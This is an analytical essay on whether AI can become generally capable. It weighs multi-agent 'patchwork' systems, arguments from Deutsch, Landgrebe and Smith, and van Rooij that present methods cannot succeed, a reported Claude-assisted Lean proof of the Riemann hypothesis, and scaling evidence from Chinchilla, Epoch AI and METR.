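Teams of AI agents do better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. In a planning task where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A patchwork AGI would have to do both kinds of work. It could give the second kind to one capable agent, but the more of that work there is, the more the collective depends on having such an agent.

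In the conference position paper *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove that teams of specialized models have an advantage over a single model. They argue that one model serving many tasks has to compromise. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number *w*, and its error is *w*² on one task and (*w* − 10)² on another. Two specialized models, one with *w* set to 0 and the other to 10, would make no error. A single model does best on average at *w* = 5, where its error is 25 on each task. Their general formula adds up these penalties over all the tasks, weighting each by how common the task is and how steeply its error rises away from the optimum.

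The compromise is unavoidable only if the model must behave the same way on both tasks. A network that can distinguish the tasks by their inputs can act as if *w* were 0 for one and 10 for the other. The proof rules this out by assuming that each task has a different best setting of the weights, with no equally good setting nearby. But large networks typically have many settings that fit their data equally well, and one of these may suit both tasks.

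Liao and colleagues also compare how fast error falls with more training data. Leaving out constants, they estimate the error as *N*^(−1/*D*) for the single model and *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*) for *K* specialists, where *N* is the number of examples, *D* is the number of dimensions of the whole problem and *d* is the number for the hardest subtask. With *K* = 10, *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, a million examples give 0.50 for the single model and 0.63 for the specialists, while a billion give 0.35 and 0.16. The specialists do better with enough data, but the formulas assume that the single model exploits none of the problem's structure, and that the router, which sends each request to a specialist, makes almost no mistakes. If the requests can be about anything, a router that accurate already has to recognise every kind of task.

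Parts of a single network can also come to specialise during training. Drexler's 2019 report describes a translation network in which a managing component sends fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. Nobody assigned the small networks their specialities. Someone could count this as a collection of narrow systems, though its developers would call it one model.

It may be hard to tell when a patchwork AGI has arrived, because there is no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose asking whether a network of agents routinely solves problems that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. People complicate the test, since a hospital's staff and software together can already do almost any kind of medical work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore look at what the people contribute. A collective that hires a radiologist to check one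 shadow on a scan could still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents had set the objectives and coordinated the work, but not if the radiologist had to tell them what to do next.

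## Arguments that present programs cannot become general

Drexler assumes that AI will eventually do every task people do, including research. There are three arguments that programs of the present kind cannot get that far, whether developers build one large model or connect many small ones. Deutsch thinks a necessary theory is missing. Landgrebe and Smith think the brain is too complex to model on a computer. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij thinks that learning human behaviour from data would take an impossible amount of computation.

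### Deutsch: nobody knows how to write the program

Deutsch has no doubt that a computer could think. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, he says that brains, chess engines and language models can all perform the same computations, so only the program distinguishes a person. He estimates that language models have roughly doubled his writing speed. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for a Dutch research organisation, he called the possibilities for applying AI "endless", which is part A of the claim in its weak reading. But he thinks AI is moving in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI.

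His case, drawn from the 2012 essay *Creative blocks* and later statements, has five premises:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. A program either has this ability or lacks it, with nothing in between.
3. A program that optimises a criterion given to it in advance lacks it.
4. All present programs work that way.
5. Nobody can build a program that has the ability without first having a theory of it.

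He concludes that improving present programs will not make them general. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarises this as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". This is close to the charge that the field commits the first-step fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an early success is part of a continuous path to the goal.

Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean more than a scientific theory. It includes a gardener's guesses, made while working, about what the garden should be, and a child's guesses about what a speaker means by a word. He contrasts this with adding 357 to 753, which he calls mindless because the objective is fixed. A critic could say that he has defined general intelligence to suit himself, since a hospital cares whether the work gets done. Deutsch can answer that some of the work is explaining. He told TNO that a program might point to the part of an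 X-ray that led it to diagnose cancer, but could not announce a new disease and explain how it develops, as a doctor could. His definition therefore has consequences for which tasks a program can do, and a program that announced and explained a new disease would count against him.

The idea that the ability to produce explanations is all or nothing has a parallel in computing, where adding the right basic operations to a limited calculator lets it compute anything a computer can. But engineers can still approach such a threshold in small steps. In *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*, a forum discussion of his essay, one reader imagines that intelligence needs four components and that chimpanzees have three. Deutsch could reply that three components still produce no explanations. The ability would then remain all or nothing, but he would have to give up the claim that present programs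 are no closer to AGI, because they might also have three components.

Deutsch holds that for hundreds of thousands of years early humans could create explanations but used the ability almost entirely to learn their own culture, and invented next to nothing. Anyone judging them by their inventions would have concluded that they lacked the ability. If it can go unnoticed for that long in people, it is not easy to show that a program lacks it.

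Deutsch argues that a criterion given in advance is not enough. He imagines asking programmers for a program that explains dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. Programmers can say in advance what a temperature converter should output, but to do the same here they would need a list of acceptable explanations, and no explanation on the list would be new. A reader in the forum discussion objected that the programmers need only write a test, because the program could generate hypotheses, compare each with the astronomical data and keep those that fit. Another replied that there are far too many hypotheses to try, and that saying creativity is just search helps no more than saying dark matter is just physics. Deutsch accepts that thinking is a search "in the broadest sense", but he says thinkers change what they are looking for as they go.

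After this exchange, the objection still holds wherever people can write a test without knowing the answer. They can do so in mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed proof of a statement that nobody has yet proved. A test for explanations of dark matter would be much weaker, because countless contrived hypotheses would fit the data.

One might also doubt that present programs have fixed criteria. Developers fix what training rewards, but a trained language model can propose a garden, be told that the owner has bad knees, and suggest a different purpose for it. Deutsch would probably say that the owner supplied the new objective. Users of current products often do supply the objective, so the argument returns to assigned goals.

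One objection to the claim that a theory must come first is that evolution produced human intelligence without one. Deutsch considers repeating the process by evolving ape-like programs in a virtual world. He says that a success would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to achieve it without causing vast suffering. This moral objection doesn't show that the attempt would fail. A participant in the forum discussion defended the claim better, arguing that a programmer trying to evolve a thinking program needs some measure of which candidates are closer to thinking, and that judging this seems to require a thinker.

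Natural selection had no such judge. According to Deutsch, it favoured people who were better at picking up one another's behaviour, and the ability to explain came with that. Developers who train networks to imitate human writing are selecting for something similar. Deutsch answers by distinguishing two kinds of imitation. Apes copy movements using inborn tricks, without understanding what the movements are for, and this restricts them to simple behaviour. Language models might also imitate without understanding, but they often imitate complicated behaviour, so his reason for thinking that apes do not understand is harder to apply to them. The lack of a theory therefore doesn't settle whether present programs can become general.

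### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A result from November 2026 provides a test of the argument in the field where it looks weakest. The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below *x* never strays from a certain smooth estimate by much more than √*x* times the logarithm of *x*.

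On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Software can check every step of a mathematical argument written in Lean.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics, certified "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two organisations behind the software, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the statement. Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* lists four checks:

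- The theorem uses a definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts had reviewed, which guards against proving a similar but easier statement.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches a statement of the hypothesis in a separate file.
- Lean's kernel, the small program that applies the rules of logic, accepted the exported proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

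*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The joint statement does not mention Alpöge's further claim to have proved a generalised version for a family of related functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the wider checks covered his theorems about that family but nothing broader, and that some repeat runs had not finished by 22 November.

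Each partner's contribution is less certain, because nearly everything known about it comes from Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a long chain of transformations, and that Claude determined the chain's length. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument.

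Alpöge also credits Claude with technical steps beyond his own command of the mathematics, writing that near the end it "far outpaced me". He warns that his description of those steps, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the two to a skilful jockey on a fast horse, in remarks reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

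Nobody outside the project can yet say how much the mathematician's guidance mattered. Anthropic has not said which version of Claude he used, and other mathematicians have not tried the same model without his guidance or a weaker model with it. He and his employer, Anthropic, also have an interest in the story, since the company listed its shares that week.

The mathematical content is unsettled too. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026), no journal had published a complete account of the proof for human readers by December. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

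Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, in the Hindustan Times, reports his first impression that the new proof works quite differently. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, as saying "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". Keating and Tao can both be right if the new ideas are in the code but nobody has yet extracted them.

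### What the proof does to Deutsch's argument

Deutsch had already accepted one hypothetical case as convincing evidence, according to The Decoder. At an event on 24 September 2025, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics. Altman added that the model could tell the story of how it had solved the problem and why it had chosen it.

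Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* objects that a model that met Altman's test might be no good at anything else. This is a fair objection if "general" means able to do a range of tasks. On Deutsch's view, one real explanation would be enough to show that a program is general, because a program that can create any explanation has the whole ability.

The Riemann proof meets only part of Altman's test. A person and a model solved a famous problem together, but neither has explained the work in a way that lets number theorists learn the idea. Claude also did not choose the problem, which Riemann posed, or the approach, which Alpöge decided. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, fits Deutsch's description of a thinker much better. He says he worked on his own proof for almost 12 years without AI. He released an unfinished draft on the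 same day as Alpöge, and mathematicians are still checking it.

Even so, the result weakens the premise about given criteria. The Lean kernel provides a fixed test, and passing it required steps that nobody had specified. Deutsch told TNO that AI may arrive at new implications of existing knowledge but cannot create anything new. He could call the proof such an implication, because every theorem follows from axioms. But he would have to say the same of theorems that people prove, and he does not regard mathematicians as mindless. When he discussed faster hardware with Sana, he gave a pure mathematician as his example of someone who could simply think ten times as much.

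Deutsch has better grounds for separating proof from explanation. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* points out that for most of history a mathematician could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so convincing people of a result also meant explaining it to them. Lean has separated the two. So far the code shows that the hypothesis is true but not why, which is roughly what Deutsch would expect from an AI. If specialists learned a new idea from an account Claude wrote, he would find that much harder to explain away.

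Deutsch's appeal to choosing the problem has a weakness, because a doctoral student who solves a problem set by her supervisor is surely thinking. He could reply that she chooses many smaller problems along the way, such as which lemma to try and when to abandon an approach. We would then have to ask how many such choices Claude made during the six weeks. The working records might show this, and would be better evidence than the fact that a person picked the topic.

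None of this establishes general capability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Automatic proof checking may be a large part of the reason. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the statistical workings of AI models with Lean's checker, an older and strictly literal kind of program. The checker can reject every faulty step in a mathematical proof, but wedding planners and doctors who suspect a new disease have no equivalent.

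### Landgrebe and Smith: the brain cannot be modelled

Deutsch expects someone to find the missing theory one day. Jobst Landgrebe, who has built AI systems for companies, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that no theory of the kind required is possible. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which reached a second edition in 2025, argues roughly as follows:

1. To build an AGI, engineers would have to emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and the rest of the nervous system, in software.
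2. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The neurocognitive system is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system constantly takes in energy, its parts change how they affect one another, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings. It also doesn't settle into a stable pattern of states, so a sample of its past, however large, may not represent its future. A pendulum clock is complicated but not complex in this sense. A conversation between two people is complex, because each remark can change what later ones mean.

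Landgrebe and Smith think narrow AI works on tasks regular enough to model, such as a board game with fixed rules or a repetitive office process, and their last chapter describes benefits it can still bring. They can therefore accept the weak reading of part A, that new applications can continue for as long as people find suitable tasks, but they have to reject the strong reading because, in their view, some cognitive tasks would always be beyond such systems.

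Emulating the brain may not be the only way to build an AGI. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person without modelling anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess is closed, whereas ordinary life keeps producing situations unlike those in any training data. But that answer depends on how well AI systems handle situations unlike their training data, which people have to measure and can't infer from the complexity of the brain alone.

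The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport answers the demand for a predictive model in the 2023 paper already mentioned. He argues that a perfect emulation may be unnecessary and could even be unhelpful. The difference between a forecast and a simulation shows why. No meteorologist can say whether it will rain in Utrecht on a given day next year, but a climate model can produce a year of realistic Dutch weather. Similarly, predicting what one particular woman will say tomorrow would require an extraordinarily exact model of her brain, but an engineer who wanted a generally intelligent system would be satisfied if it behaved like some person, and people already differ a good deal from one another.

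Defenders of the book could reply that small errors might accumulate until the simulation stopped behaving like any person. That could happen, but complexity alone doesn't show that it must. Weather is a standard example of a complex system, and GraphCast makes useful forecasts of it up to about ten days ahead.

Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is practically impossible with present mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible, as a square circle is, or that nobody could ever devise a different kind of theory. They might accept this and reply that engineers have to work with the mathematics that exists. Their conclusion would then be a forecast about research rather than a proof. It would also be closer to Deutsch's position than their title suggests, though Deutsch thinks the missing piece is a theory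 of creativity rather than new mathematics.

### Van Rooij and colleagues: learning would take too long

The argument nearest to a mathematical proof assumes nothing about how brains work. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce human-like behaviour by machine learning. They give her better conditions than any real developer has. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for.

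Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the subset that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat 1% by a margin, ε(*n*), which may shrink as the descriptions get longer, but not too quickly. This is an extremely low standard for human-likeness.

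The theorem states that this learning problem is intractable. No method can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, unless a large family of notoriously hard problems, known as NP, also has fast randomised solutions. Almost all computer scientists doubt that it does.

The proof turns a known hard problem into Ingenia's. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is hard to tell whether a short program fits the data perfectly or no short program does better than chance, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a fast method, you could give her the data and try the program she produced on fresh examples. If it beat chance, a good program exists. If it failed, none does, because her method would have found one. Her method would therefore answer Hirahara's question quickly, which is almost certainly impossible.

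Intractable problems become impractical to solve even at modest sizes. If the number of steps doubles each time the description grows by one unit, a description of length 100 requires about 10³⁰ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no one will achieve human-like AI this way in practice, and that psychologists should not draw conclusions about the mind from current systems, which are at best poor imitations.

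To get from the theorem to that conclusion, they need three assumptions:

1. Hard problems of this family have no fast solution.
2. Building a human-like AI by machine learning means solving the problem as they define it.
3. What holds for the problem in general holds for the examples that people actually produce.

Hardly anyone will dispute the assumption about hard problems, although nobody has proved it. But the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects that the proof also relies on an unjustified assumption about how the situations and behaviours in the examples are distributed. Under the theorem, no method works for every possible distribution, but Ingenia only needs a method that works for the distribution of human behaviour, which might be among the easier cases.

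Nurses' rotas show that a problem can be intractable in general and still be solved in practice. A mathematician could construct a set of staffing constraints for which no computer could find a rota in a reasonable time. Real hospitals still publish a rota every month, because their constraints have a structure that software can exploit.

The proof also appears to use no fact about people. Every step still follows if we replace "human-like behaviour" with "the label a radiologist would give this chest scan". The same reasoning would then show that no one can train a network to label scans better than chance, yet developers have done this many times. Either the reasoning fails only for scans, because they have helpful structure, or it fails for human behaviour too.

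Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that scans are a small and regular domain, while human behaviour depends on almost anything that has happened before. They could add that engineers who rely on helpful structure ought to say what it is. That is reasonable, and nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn. But showing that something is impossible takes more than the lack of a proof that it is possible. According to Guerzhoy, repairing the argument would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that the hard cases occur in human behaviour. It would also require allowing for the inductive biases of real learning systems, meaning their tendency to find some patterns before others, because a method can do well on the patterns it favours and badly on most others.

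The definition of Ingenia's task is also open to challenge. She has to reproduce what people would do, but a generally capable system only has to do the work. Van Rooij and colleagues have a good reason to define the task this way, since they want to know whether AI can serve as a model of the human mind. Human-likeness matters much less to a hospital or a mathematician. Lean, for example, accepted a 17-million-line proof that no person would write.

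## The argument that scaling leads from narrow training to general capability

Even if nobody can prove that present methods must fail, their supporters still need a reason to expect success. Many of them point to scaling. Unlike Drexler, they expect general capability to come mainly from one method of training, applied to ever larger networks, and not from a growing collection of services. Their argument has four premises:

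1. To predict varied data well, a network needs internal structure that is useful for many tasks.
2. Prediction keeps improving as developers increase model size, data and computing power.
3. Better prediction shows up as ability on many tasks.
4. Developers can add whatever is still missing through further training and a harness.

If all four are true, training on a narrow task can lead to general capability, and part C of the claim is false.

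### A narrow task with broad content

Next-token prediction is as narrow a task as chess, because the training procedure scores every prediction with the same formula. But the text can be about anything. Suppose a hospital letter reads "We stopped her ibuprofen because she takes" and the next word is "warfarin", a drug that prevents blood clots. A network that has learned only which drugs are common might give "warfarin" a probability of 2%, for a penalty of 3.9. One that has also learned that the two drugs together can cause bleeding might give it 40%, for a penalty of 0.9. The training therefore favours learning some pharmacology, even though nobody set that as a goal.

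A more theoretical version of this premise starts from the fact that a good predictor is also a good compressor, because software can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits if the network gave it probability *p*. The best compression often requires finding the rule behind the data. To store a million multiplication problems with their answers, for example, you could leave out the answers and keep one short program that multiplies. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining on internet-scale data as a limited approximation of universal compression, an ideal that would exploit any pattern a computer could find. In theory, adding planning to a predictor that reached this ideal would produce a general agent.

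No computer can reach that ideal, and Genewein and colleagues call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. A real network can also reduce its penalty with shortcuts, as the work on arithmetic showed. Li and Webb's small networks learned the abstract pattern only when their training examples were varied enough. The premise is therefore plausible for a network trained on much of what people have written, but we cannot infer from it which abilities that network will have.

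### The Bitter Lesson and GPT-3

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known historical case for scaling, argues that throughout 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess machine that defeated Kasparov relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges. Sutton says built-in knowledge always helps at first but eventually holds progress back.

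Sutton's examples are all narrow tasks. They are good evidence that one method can succeed in many fields, but a chess program and a speech recogniser built by the same method are still two narrow systems. Sutton also wants agents that can make discoveries rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. A network trained on human writing is arguably the second kind, which helps explain why he believes in the power of computation but thinks language models are the wrong starting point.

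GPT-3 was a more direct test, because one network had to do many tasks. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a language model and then trained it again for each task on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) asked whether a large enough model could skip the second stage. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for GPT-3. For each task, they put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, a method they called few-shot learning.

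On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it equalled or beat models trained specifically for such questions that also had to answer from memory. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. Larger models apparently made better use of the examples, as you would expect if scale improved the ability to take up new tasks. GPT-3 still did badly at some tasks, including judging whether one statement follows from another and some reading comprehension tests.

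Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks it had already seen in training. They looked for tasks unlikely to be in the training data, such as using an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. But the model had probably seen exercises of this kind, since schoolbooks are full of them.

### Working through the Chinchilla formula

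In 2022 researchers at DeepMind measured how prediction improves with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the loss, the average penalty per token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The middle term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the last is that from limited training data.

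To test their findings, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the middle term is 0.083 and the last is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. The computing needed is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so this improvement requires about a hundred times as much.

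| | Parameters | Tokens | Computing | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Ideal predictor | – | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

In the 2022 formula, each hundredfold increase in computing roughly halves the avoidable loss. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. They estimate that counting more efficient algorithms as well brings the growth in effective computing to about tenfold a year, which shortens the time to about two years.

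The corrected column comes from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the points on a published graph. They found that the 2022 formula fitted those results badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes a surprisingly large difference when *D* is in the billions. Their fitting software had also stopped too early, as one of the team later confirmed. The corrected formula is:

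*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The correction matters for the exact numbers. Before rounding, the 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.814 for the model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, slightly below the corrected estimate for an ideal predictor. If the correction is right, no model could reach that loss on this kind of text, although that estimate has a standard error of 0.03.

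The correction did not change the practical advice to increase model size and training data in roughly equal proportion. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, whereas their original formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports this advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

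*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the models it was fitted to well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computing between those models and the predicted ones grows. For the second premise, there is therefore strong evidence that scaling improves models, but weaker evidence about how much it will improve them many steps ahead.

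Developers might also run out of data, computing or power. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will be exhausted later this decade, and the last model in the table would need 140 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, in work that Google DeepMind commissioned, judged that developers could probably overcome each of the limits on computing, power and data up to 2030. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months, according to a summary by Globaia. METR had changed its opinion several times during the assessment, and according to the summary it may have missed some obstacles.

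### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, many of which take little knowledge to predict. In the ibuprofen letter, learning about drug interactions reduced the penalty on one token by 3.0. If such a token occurs once in every thousand, the average loss falls by only 0.003. The formula therefore does not show whether a drop from 1.94 to 1.81 reflects a great deal of new knowledge or mostly better guesses about style and punctuation.

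When a task has several steps, gradual improvement in each step can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in 11% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 60%. Genewein and colleagues note that at least some apparent jumps may come from how researchers score the results.

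Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, shows how loosely loss and ability are connected. The two models used roughly the same amount of computing. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla, but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, less than 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, over a year later.

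Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of 57 subjects, the same in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. On another collection of 62 tasks, it did worse on four, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. These results support the third premise as a claim about averages, but not the stronger claim that every ability improves whenever the loss falls.

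### What the current trends measure

Researchers now track abilities more directly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

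It is tempting to call this rise the result of scaling, but individual models in Epoch AI's data suggest a mixture of causes:

- **Size:** Meta released Llama 3.1 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which scored 115, 125 and 129. Bigger was better, though the last step, nearly six times as many parameters, added less than 4 points.
- **Further training:** DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained network behind its V3 model. V3 scored 133 and R1 scored 140, a gain of more than a year's progress at the slower rate.
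- **Better methods and data:** In April 2026 a model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters scored 145, 16 points more than the largest Llama 3.1.

The Llama scores are evidence for the third premise, because the versions differ mainly in scale. R1 is evidence for the fourth, because developers added an ability that pretraining had left weak. The Alibaba model shows that a rising index does not by itself prove that larger networks caused the rise.

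An average could also rise because of a few large gains among many failures. A January 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that scores on different benchmarks correlate well, even across domains, which is evidence against the idea that models are improving at only a few things. The correlation does not show that improvement in one domain causes improvement in another. Developers usually add training in mathematics, programming and other subjects at the same time, so scores would rise together even without transfer.

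METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take and gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in the calculations in March 2026.

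METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method's limits. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Most of those tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most paid work, and agents do worse when a task is messier. METR bases its human times on skilled people who are new to the project, so a task it counts as eight hours might take an experienced employee much less.

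Even within this range of tasks, a model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing the horizon is therefore not enough to predict which of these groups a new task will fall into.

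Time horizons in other kinds of work show similar growth at different levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers self-driving, computer use and other areas, using less detailed data. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons in some field were a hundredth of those in software and grew at the same rate, the field would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is nearly four years if horizons double every seven months, or about 19 months if they double every 89 days. On those assumptions, unevenness between fields would delay general capability rather than prevent it, but METR has not shown that every field follows the same trend.

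### The first-step fallacy

Sceptics can accept all these measurements of progress and still deny that the progress leads to general capability. They accuse supporters of scaling of the first-step fallacy, a charge that the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel brought against AI researchers in the 1960s. Dreyfus revived it in 2012 with the example of someone climbing a hill, who gets higher with each step but has no assurance of eventually reaching the sky.

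The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the objection to language models in 2021. She rejected the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, and argued that GPT-3 was not a first step towards AGI because it lacked common sense.

The objection is right that these trends alone don't establish that scaling will lead to general capability. The Chinchilla formula doesn't specify the loss at which a model becomes general, and a doubling time doesn't show whether some kinds of work will stay out of reach. But the objection doesn't show that scaling will fail. Steady progress can reach a goal, as when a climber goes uphill to a mountain hut, but predicting whether it will requires knowing what lies ahead as well as the rate of progress.

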